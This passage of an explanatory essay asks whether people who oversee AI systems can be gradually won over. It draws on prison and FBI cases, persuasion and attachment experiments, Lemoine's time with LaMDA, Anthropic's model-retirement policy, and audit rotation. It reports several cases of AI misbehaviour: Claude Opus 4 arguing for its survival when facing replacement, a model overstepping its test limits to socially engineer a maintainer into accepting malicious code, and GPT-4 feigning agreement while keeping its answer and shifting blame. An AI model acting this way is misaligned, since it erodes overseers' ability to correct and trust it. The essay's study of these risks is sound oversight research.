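The New York prison system could also have learned from an earlier case. In 2003 two murderers escaped from Elmira, another maximum-security prison in the state, in circumstances that Scott found similar. The system didn't fully learn from the 2015 escape either. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports that Scott later found continuing security lapses at Clinton and other prisons in the state.

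### The cases that nobody investigates

Inquiries are very good at establishing what happened and in what order. The Justice Department's inspector general could show that the blanket exemption came before the first serious warning, and could use customs records to check a supervisor's changing story about the airport. No survey of handlers or prison officers would have produced that evidence. An inquiry can also trace a warning from person to person and find who failed to pursue it.

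But investigators know how the case ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In 1987 Leung asked a Chinese consular official to call her from a pay telephone. An agent looked into it and closed the matter when he learned that she was an FBI source, and nobody recorded why she had made the request. In hindsight this looks like a missed chance to catch her, but secret contact with Chinese officials was more or less her job at the time, and other double agents' files may well contain similar calls that meant nothing.

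The people involved may also mislead investigators. Some staff at Clinton refused to cooperate even with immunity from prosecution, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016). Much of the account of the escape comes from Sweat, who boasted to police that the whole plan was his idea. By the time Smith explained why he kept Leung, his own lies had ruined his reputation, and he had a strong motive to stress his faith in her value.

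An inquiry into one disaster also can't show how often similar contact ends well. Palmer had presumably been doing small favours for prisoners for much of his 27-year career, and the other prisoners didn't escape. Many FBI agents must have handled a single source for ten years or more without sleeping with them, lying for them or giving them secrets, but the evidence leaves those agents out because nobody holds inquiries into them.

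The FBI collected something closer to a general figure after Smith's arrest, when it began reviewing its Chinese sources, starting with the longest-running and most problematic. By December 2005 it had finished several dozen full reviews, and reviewers recommended dropping fewer than 10% of the sources because of problems with control or reliability. The rate among ordinary sources was probably lower, since the FBI had started with the worrying ones. But the reviewers were judging the sources rather than the handlers, and Leung had looked reliable on paper for most of 18 years.

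## Experiments on persuasion by AI and attachment to it

The prison files, clinical cases and official inquiries all lack a comparison group. Experimenters can create one by deciding at random who talks to an AI, for how long and to which version of it. Most of the large experiments of this kind come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. These experiments measure effects on real people, whereas Claude played the targets in Anthropic's manipulation test for Mythos 5.1.

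*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) divides AISI's research on influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. The largest studies are on persuasion, but relationship-seeking is probably closer to how an overseer would gradually be won over.

### The persuasion study of 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, once at the start and again at the end. In between, most had a text conversation with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

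The effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings at the end, in percentage points. If the control group finishes at 50 and the other group at 59, the effect is 9 points. That could happen because everyone moved by 9 points or because a few people moved a lot while the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

The average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

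Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two releases of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, which raised one small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

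Giving the models information about the people they were talking to added less than one point. But the models only had the participants' opinions and some demographic details, which is much less than a model could learn about an overseer over six months. The result is therefore limited reassurance about an AI that studies its overseer as carefully as Reed, the hypothetical prisoner, studied Tom before asking for anything.

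The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the checked claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because one model that was told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models probably made more errors as they made more claims. An AI could therefore convince a reviewer with a long, partly false justification for what it did, without planning to deceive her.

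A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### AI against expert persuaders

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) reviewed two years of this work, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It concludes that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

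| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
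| AI | An instruction to use facts and evidence | About 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, could earn cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

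In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, measured by whether people completed every step of signing a petition. Clearing a flag takes about as little effort as signing a petition, although a reviewer has a professional duty to get it right.

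These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

Some writers doubt that these results carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies could use the technology. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend beyond the lab. One likely reason is that few people will sit through a 14-minute political argument unless someone pays them. That reason doesn't apply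 to overseers at AI labs, who are paid to read what a model writes.

The AISI review also describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the testers had allowed and used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. A maintainer's role is similar to an overseer's, because maintainers decide which changes go into a project.

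### Four weeks with a friendly AI

AISI's main evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. In the larger one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the smaller one, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

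All participants talked to the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, but the researchers adjusted its internal activity to produce five levels of warmth. At the coldest level, the model was formal and distant. At the warmest, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, confided in people and showed interest in them. Half the participants discussed personal matters and half discussed politics.

Attachment was strongest at half the maximum warmth setting, and the warmest version put some people off. When the week's conversations ended, participants who had used the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale than those who had used the cold versions, and they felt 10 points more understood. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 in the same way, and the typical 2025 model was more than halfway from neutral to the setting where attachment peaked.

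People enjoyed the warm versions less as time went on. In the first session, they rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Yet sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the warm versions. For 23% of participants, this sadness went up while enjoyment went down. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show it. If the conversations were also personal, it would be one more for every 11.

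Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. So the attachment may not have grown steadily, and some people may have noticed it only when they had to stop. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

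An overseer could easily miss this kind of attachment in herself. If someone asked Nadia, the hypothetical reviewer, whether she enjoyed working with the model, she might truthfully say that the novelty had worn off months ago. A better question would be how she would feel if the lab moved her to another model tomorrow.

After the month, users of the warm versions also saw the AI as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14 points. They rated AI systems in general as more likely to be conscious, by 5 points, an effect that didn't appear after a single session. Whether AI systems are conscious can't depend on which version a participant used, so some people's beliefs must have changed for a bad reason. This resembles an overseer being won over, except that the participants didn't have to make any decisions about the AI.

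But participants did not rate the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones at any point in the month. They could like a model more, and feel sadder about leaving it, without overrating its work. This is encouraging for AI labs, since an overseer's main task is to judge what a model does.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a trial of the same length with 981 people, who had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants received $100 for finishing, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

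Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and participants socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might have caused both changes. AISI's trials also lacked such a group, but Kirk and colleagues compared the warm and cold versions and found no difference in participants' emotional or social health.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. This result sounds the most alarming but is also the weakest, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone who was becoming lonely or attached for other reasons might well have talked for longer. Emotional dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

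The two trials seem to have conflicting results on personal conversations. In AISI's trial, personal conversations increased people's reliance on the AI by almost 9 points compared with political ones. Fang and colleagues found that personal topics slightly reduced emotional dependence compared with a free choice of topic. Both results could be right, since the comparisons differ and AISI's measure of reliance included using information from the AI, which has little to do with emotion.

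In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavy users on impersonal topics showed more dependence than heavy users who could talk about anything. This is only a correlation, but it gives no evidence that impersonal conversation protects overseers, most of whom talk to a model about work. A rule against personal chat might do less than a lab would hope.

### Experiments on later judgments

An AI that learns from slightly biased people tends to amplify their bias, and people who then interact with it become more biased themselves. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports this effect in experiments with 1,401 participants. The amplification was significantly greater than when people interacted with each other, partly because of how people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

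The training loop that Mitchell and her co-authors describe could change raters at an AI company in a similar way. If their ratings taught a model to excuse its mistakes gracefully, the raters might come to see graceful excuses as normal. This is a guess, because Glickman and Sharot's experiments covered perception, emotion and social judgment rather than approval of an AI's conduct. But if it is right, asking raters whether they had changed would reveal very little.

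People can also come to trust an AI more because it has misled them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI shifted average belief substantially in both directions. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and afterward trusted AI more, than those who heard the case against it. A reviewer's feeling that a model has been open and cooperative is therefore poor evidence that it has been honest. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

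The Transmitter reports that participants in experiments on sycophantic models often called a model "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own views. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. An overseer who gets such answers about her own past decisions might be slower to admit that she approved something she shouldn't have.

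Robot experiments test more directly whether people will protect a machine. *It was Tragic* (2025) reviews several of them. In a 2007 experiment, people hesitated more to turn off a robot that was intelligent and pleasant than one that was less so. In a 2018 experiment, participants tended to leave a robot on when it protested emotionally. In the paper's own study, participants reacted very negatively to a robot's standard shutdown, and the word "tragic" in the title apparently came from one of them.

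People can be reluctant to switch off a machine they have known only briefly. But leaving a harmless robot running isn't a mistake. To show that participants have been won over, an experiment would have to give them a good reason to switch the machine off, then test whether they demand more evidence against a pleasant machine than against an unpleasant one. Robots also have bodies, which may make them easier to pity than a model that a reviewer knows mostly from its logs.

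### How overseers differ from the participants

The participants who completed AISI's four-week trial spent roughly 100 to 210 minutes in total talking to the AI. If Nadia spent four hours a day on one model's activity, she would pass that on her first day and reach about 500 hours after six months, more than 140 times as long as any participant. Much of that time would go to reading logs, which may create less attachment than talking. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial, notes that earlier trials of this kind lasted three to five weeks, so these trials don't show the effects of six months of exposure either.

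It isn't obvious how these results scale up to repeated conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question. Suppose that one conversation shifts an opinion by 10 points, that 40% of any shift survives a month, and that there is a new conversation every month. The total shift just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and it would level off just below 17. With daily conversations, each shift would have much less time to fade, so the total could be far higher. But people might also get bored or stop listening, as participants did to some extent with the warm models.

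The other differences mostly make overseers seem less susceptible than the participants. Overseers are trained, know that a model may mislead them, and are employed to find fault, whereas the participants had agreed to chat. The models in the persuasion studies were also told to persuade. A lab wouldn't normally give a model under review that instruction, so those studies are better evidence about deliberate manipulation than about drift.

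Hardly any of the outcomes these studies measure resemble an overseer's decision. A person who changes her mind about housing policy after hearing many facts may be reasonable, but the studies count her the same as someone who has been misled. Researchers could use AISI's method to run a much better test, giving one group of reviewers a warm version of a model and another group a cold version of it for several months. They could then plant the same forged approvals in both sets of logs. If the group with the warm version excused more forgeries, the model's manner would have to be the cause.

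### Whether forewarning and expertise protect people

Everyone who oversees an AI knows that it is an AI, but knowing this does very little on its own to protect them from being persuaded. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk briefly to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that it was AI. At least 98% of people in every group had realised they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

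A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. They still moved by 6.3 points, about half as much, despite having just read that the chatbot would try to persuade them. They also argued back more and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder.

A much vaguer warning may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some first read a short notice that AI models can sound confident, may have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Warnings cut the shift in attitudes by 48%, and naming the side the AI would take made no significant difference. The warnings also didn't significantly lower people's general trust in AI, which suggests that a lab could warn its overseers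 without making them suspicious of everything, a problem that prison trainers have also had to worry about.

In a third set of experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't notice the bias. Telling them about the bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

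One possible explanation is that a warning helps people argue back, but the writing assistant gave its users no argument to answer, and they put its views into their own words. If so, a warning would help Nadia when a model claims that a colleague gave approval in a meeting. It would help less when she has spent six months getting used to the model's manner, because no particular message would make her suspicious.

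Debriefing people after an AI has tried to persuade them has mixed results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants picked a book and could later take a cash bonus instead. After a debriefing message, the share who kept the book fell by only 1 to 5 points. But corrections reversed the effect of the AI that promoted conspiracy theories. A specific false belief may be easier to undo than a preference that people now regard as their own.

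There is less evidence on expertise. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A lead over human persuaders doesn't show how far the AI moved well-informed people overall, and knowing about a policy isn't the same as being trained to inspect an AI. Experience with AI doesn't obviously protect people from attachment either. In a survey before AISI's four-week trial, heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have turned to it for company or emotional support. They may have liked AI from the start, but many overseers probably did too.

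Both studies in which warnings worked tested a single conversation, minutes after the warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the effect may weaken as people get used to the warning. An overseer might read a warning during her training and then work with the model for a year.

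## Reports of people who test, check or work on AI systems

The experiments on persuasion and attachment used members of the public. Evidence about people who test or check AI systems at work comes from a handful of reports: an engineer who decided that a chatbot was a person, some consultants who argued with GPT-4, and a few remarks from AI companies about their own staff. This evidence is thin, and there may be more cases than reports, because testers often sign confidentiality agreements and an overseer who has gradually become lenient may not notice.

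### The AI-box role-plays

Long before any AI could hold a proper conversation, people worried that one might talk its way past an overseer. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe in a sealed computer with a single text channel to its makers, and who couldn't imagine anything it might write that would make them let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours. He played two games, offering to pay the other player $10 in one and $20 in the other if they kept him in, and both players let him out.

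Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two. The players had agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what worked. Yudkowsky calls the results of such games "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, they show that someone who is certain he can't be persuaded may be wrong, as some senior therapists were about themselves. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 seem mainly to have involved models acting without people's knowledge, not winning staff over.

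### Blake Lemoine's months with LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing LaMDA, the company's unreleased system for generating chatbots. He was checking whether its answers showed prejudice, for example against certain religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). His group was also checking LaMDA for hate speech and other toxic output. Lemoine's task was fairly narrow and didn't include judging whether LaMDA had feelings.

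The conversations went well beyond the task. In one transcript, a LaMDA chatbot describes itself as a person and discusses its rights and fears. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that the testing persuaded Lemoine that the model was self-aware. In a post quoted by SCIFI.radio, he later wrote that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" for six months about what it wanted and what its rights were. He said it wanted Google to acknowledge it as an employee rather than as property.

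Lemoine began to act on LaMDA's behalf. He and a colleague put some of the conversations into a document for others at Google. Lemoine wrote in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that nobody could yet say "definitively" whether LaMDA was sentient (able to feel or experience things), but that people should take the question seriously. The two also presented their evidence to a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas.

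Google's executives dismissed the evidence, and Lemoine went public with about 20 pages of questions and answers, according to Popular Science. He wrote on Twitter that Google might call this sharing proprietary property, but he called it sharing a discussion with "one of my coworkers". Dazed quotes his complaint that only a handful of people at Google treated LaMDA's consent as relevant. By his own account, he invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA. Shortly before he lost access to his work account, he emailed about 200 colleagues, asking them to take good care of LaMDA in his absence.

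Google put Lemoine on leave in June 2022 and fired him in July. In a statement that TechTarget quotes, the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies. The stated reason for firing him was therefore his disclosures rather than his beliefs. When Futurism interviewed him later, after chatbots had become a large industry, he still believed that some AI systems were sentient.

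### The case against Lemoine's conclusion

Hundreds of other Google researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and reached a different conclusion, according to a New York Times report cited by Popular Science. Google had an interest in that conclusion, since a sentient product would be awkward to sell. But the transcript has problems regardless of Google's motives.

The published version of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022) explains that Lemoine and his colleague joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts to make them easier to read. They did not edit LaMDA's replies. These changes were probably harmless in most places, but a chatbot's reply depends heavily on the exact words before it, so readers can't tell what some of the replies were answering.

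Lemoine also asked LaMDA leading questions. *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*, by Curtis and Savulescu, reproduces an exchange in which he tells LaMDA he is assuming that it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA agrees. At the start of the transcript, before Lemoine had raised the subject of sentience, LaMDA had introduced itself as an "automatic language model". A language model produces text that plausibly continues a conversation, and agreement is a plausible reply to someone who takes its sentience for granted. LaMDA also produced several possible replies each time and gave the one with the highest rating, which would tend to favour answers that people like.

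Lemoine could have checked whether LaMDA was just agreeing with his suggestions by telling it, in a fresh session, that he assumed it would like people to stop calling it sentient. If it had agreed just as warmly, six months of consistent answers would mostly have shown that he had asked in a consistent way. A firm refusal would have ruled out this simplest explanation, but it wouldn't have proved that LaMDA had experiences, because training can also make a model's answers stable.

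### Whether LaMDA won him over

There is a good case that LaMDA gradually won Lemoine over. His view developed over months of conversation, and colleagues who had used the same system didn't share it. This is roughly the difference between Nadia, the hypothetical AI reviewer, and a fresh reviewer with the same logs. Lemoine called LaMDA a coworker and pressed for others to seek its consent, which looks like identification with it. His farewell email suggests attachment.

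The comparison with his colleagues is weaker than it looks, though. Many of them may have used LaMDA only briefly, or for work in which its rights never came up. Unlike most of them, Lemoine identifies as a Christian mystic, and TechTarget reports that his view of LaMDA rested on his spiritual beliefs. Someone with those beliefs might have reached the same conclusion within a week. The persuasive effects in AISI's experiments mostly faded within months, while Lemoine kept his view long after he lost access to LaMDA. That fits a settled belief better than a passing effect of LaMDA's manner, although by then he had defended the belief publicly, which makes any belief harder to give up.

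It's also hard to say how much belief the evidence warranted. If Nadia excuses a forged approval, someone can look for the original message and find that it doesn't exist. Nobody can check sentience that way, because researchers disagree about what would count as evidence for it. Lemoine was entitled to make the modest claim in his internal document. He had less basis for his later certainty, which relied heavily on what LaMDA wrote about itself in answer to leading questions. The months of contact were probably a large part of why he found those answers so convincing.

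Lemoine raised a reasonable question, but he became much surer of the answer than the transcripts justified. This doesn't mean he failed at his assigned job. A tester can believe that a system deserves better treatment and still report its faults, and none of these accounts suggests that he marked LaMDA's answers about religion too kindly or told Google that the system was safe when it wasn't.

Lemoine was open about his views, unlike James Smith, the FBI handler who hid his affair with a source. He told his colleagues, then a vice president, then the public. An overseer who says he has taken the model's side is fairly easy to deal with, because his managers can ask somebody else to check his work. Overseers who say nothing are a bigger problem, and their cases don't reach the press. If other testers concluded that Google fired Lemoine for caring about LaMDA, rather than for publishing confidential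 material, they had a reason to hide similar feelings.

### How Anthropic treats retired models

Three years after Google fired Lemoine, Anthropic published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). The company promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released, and of future models that its own staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but doesn't promise to act on them.

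Anthropic gives four reasons for retiring models more gently, and it calls concern for the models' welfare the most speculative. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it did more worrying things when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make this less likely. The other two reasons are that some users value particular models and that researchers want to study old ones.

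Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's responses were generally neutral about its retirement and included requests to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic drew up a standard interview procedure and published a pilot support page.

The company went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model. The model also has a newsletter, for which it was to write weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them, and have set a high bar for vetoing any. The Decoder criticized the company in an article titled *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

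The newsletter's origin partly supports that criticism. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic's staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed enthusiastically. The staff supplied part of the answer, as Lemoine did when he asked LaMDA what it wanted people to know. Anthropic does admit that the setting can bias a model's replies, and that it is still uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

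This doesn't mean that Opus 3 won the company over. Anthropic made the decision in public, gave its reasons and said it wasn't promising the same to every model. An overseer who has been won over usually makes exceptions quietly, and they concern the things she is supposed to check. Letting a new model skip a safety test could be a large risk, unlike letting an old model write essays that staff read first.

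But the policy makes it harder to recognise an overseer who has taken a model's side. In 2022, a tester who spoke of a chatbot's consent stood out among his colleagues. At a company that says it wants "caring, collaborative, and high-trust relationships" with its models, someone doing her job well could say the same thing. A manager would learn more from an overseer's decisions than from how she talks about the model.

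### Staff who are fond of a particular model

Anthropic says it chose to keep Opus 3 available partly because the model was "beloved by many users—both inside and outside Anthropic". This is one of the few public statements that an AI company's own staff have grown fond of a model. It also suggests that their fondness played some part in a decision that favoured the model, since keeping models available costs money and Anthropic says it can't do so for all of them.

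This is weak evidence about oversight. Anthropic doesn't say how many employees felt this way or what jobs they did, and someone in sales can love a model without doing any harm. A company also has a commercial reason to describe its product as beloved. Amanda Askell's remark about Claude's lack of memory is more personal, but it's only a passing comment.

Some members of the public have become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. Some had practical complaints, such as the replacement being worse at tasks they had used GPT-4o for, but others wrote as though they had lost a friend. These users had chosen a chatbot for their own purposes and had no duty to judge it fairly, so their reaction doesn't show how often testers become attached to a model or whether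 attachment affects their work.

A lab could test fairly cheaply whether long-serving evaluators favour particular models. It could give them transcripts from several models, with the names removed or switched. If they excused the same lapse more often when they thought a favourite model had committed it, the name would have to be the reason. Anthropic has already found a slight bias of this kind in Mythos 5.1, and people who have worked with Claude for years could take much the same test. The test would miss any favouritism that depends on recognising a model's style, though, and experienced staff might well recognise Opus 3 from a paragraph or two.

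### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick examined how 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tried to validate answers from GPT-4. According to Walsh in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, the consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and the model's replies.

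The consultants checked GPT-4's work by testing its facts, pointing out inconsistencies and arguing for other answers. The researchers sorted the model's persuasive tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of rhetorical appeal. Some replies appealed to credibility, for example by apologising for an error and treating it as minor. Some appealed to logic, with precise figures and comparisons that supported the original recommendation. Others appealed to emotion, by praising the consultant's judgment or describing the work as something "we" were doing together.

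GPT-4 argued more forcefully the more the consultants challenged it. A consultant might think, for example, that the model has misread one brand's sales. When she first questions the recommendation, the model responds with many statistics that support it. When she objects again, it apologises, compliments her and assures her that it has been careful, but still recommends the same brand. If she keeps going, the exchange starts to resemble a sales pitch, as the model uses a wider mix of appeals and tries to build rapport.

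The apologies are probably the most misleading part. In some replies, the model told consultants they were correct but left its conclusion unchanged. A reviewer who reads "You are correct in your assessment" may feel she has won the argument and not notice that the recommendation is the same. In one reply, the model apologised for "the confusion" and told the consultant that he seemed not to have provided any financial data, which shifted the blame to him.

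Randazzo concludes that people in this position may accept an answer because the model has persuaded them or just worn them down. That may well happen, but Walsh doesn't say how many of the 72 gave in, and a long argument from GPT-4 isn't evidence that anyone believed it. The consultants also decided how hard to push, and those who pushed hardest may have been facing the worst answers. The study therefore can't separate the effect of challenging the model from the effect of whatever prompted the challenge.

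Accounts of the study also differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. Most likely, 244 people used GPT-4 for the task and only 72 of them tried to validate its answers. If so, about 70% didn't seriously challenge the model, which might be a bigger problem for oversight than the arguments it gave the rest.

The education researcher Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, and says that a business student might defend his work against a professor in much the same way. His objection is reasonable, because although the researchers had an intended answer, choosing a brand to invest in leaves more room for argument than checking whether a message exists. A person who asks a model to justify itself is also asking for a reply full of reasons. Such a reply becomes a problem when the reasons are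 wrong, or when the model keeps its conclusion after she has shown that they are.

Downes also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023. Models have changed a lot since then, and newer ones may back down more readily or argue much better. All the consultants came from one firm and worked on one business case. People who check models for a living at an AI lab might react differently, and would at least have more practice at disagreeing with a model.

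The consultants also differ from people who are won over through months of contact, because they worked on one task and had no long history with the model to protect. The study is most useful as a warning about where to check an AI's claims. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat, as Nadia did when she still looked for the original messages. If she had asked the model instead, she might have received an apology, a table of past approvals and praise for her thoroughness.

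Over several months, a reviewer who gets three screens of argument every time she objects might start to object less, whether or not she likes the model.

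## Studies of rotation and independence among auditors and inspectors

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI reviewers grow more lenient the longer they work with one model. Researchers have measured something close to this in financial auditors, because many countries require auditors to change clients after a fixed time and audits leave extensive numerical records. Like Nadia, the hypothetical AI reviewer, auditors read another party's account of its own conduct and decide whether to believe it.

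### The familiarity threat in financial audit

A company's managers draw up its accounts, and an outside audit firm checks them under the direction of a senior accountant called the engagement partner. Accountants use the term "familiarity threat" for the danger that she will become too close to the client or too ready to trust it. This doesn't require friendship. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) points out that a partner may become less vigilant over the years, or resist changing procedures she approved herself.

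American audit partners have had to rotate off clients since the 1970s. At first a partner could stay with a client for seven years and return after two. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, led to a limit of five years, after which the partner must stay away for another five. The same limit applies to the partner who reviews the lead partner's work. China adopted a rotation rule in 2003, according to CUHK Business School.

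The objection to these rules is that a partner may need years to understand a large company, and her successor has to start again. Rotation therefore trades some knowledge of the company for some independence from it. The two best-known studies differ on whether the gain is worth the loss.

### Chinese auditors before and after a handover

In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang had unusually direct evidence from China. They could see audit adjustments, the changes auditors make to a company's draft figures. Outsiders normally see only the final accounts, so they can't tell what the auditor caught.

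ACCA (2018), an accountancy body, reported that auditors made adjustments in 75% of new partners' first years and 77% of partners' last years before a forced handover, compared with 66% of years that mandatory rotation didn't affect. Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profits as raised them, and the reductions averaged 16.2%. Managers usually want to report higher profits, so most of these adjustments probably went against the client's wishes.

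A newcomer can be expected to find more to correct, but the corrections in the departing partner's last year are more surprising. The partner has known the client longest by then, so if familiarity steadily made auditors more lenient, that year should have the fewest. Lennox and colleagues attribute the result to a peer review effect, which is the likely explanation. The departing partner knows that a colleague will soon go through the files, so she tidies them up first. Much of the benefit of rotation would then come from expecting a stranger's check, and would begin before the new partner takes over. In 18 years, James Smith never had to prepare his source's file for a successor, and the FBI later abandoned the time limit that would have made other handlers do so.

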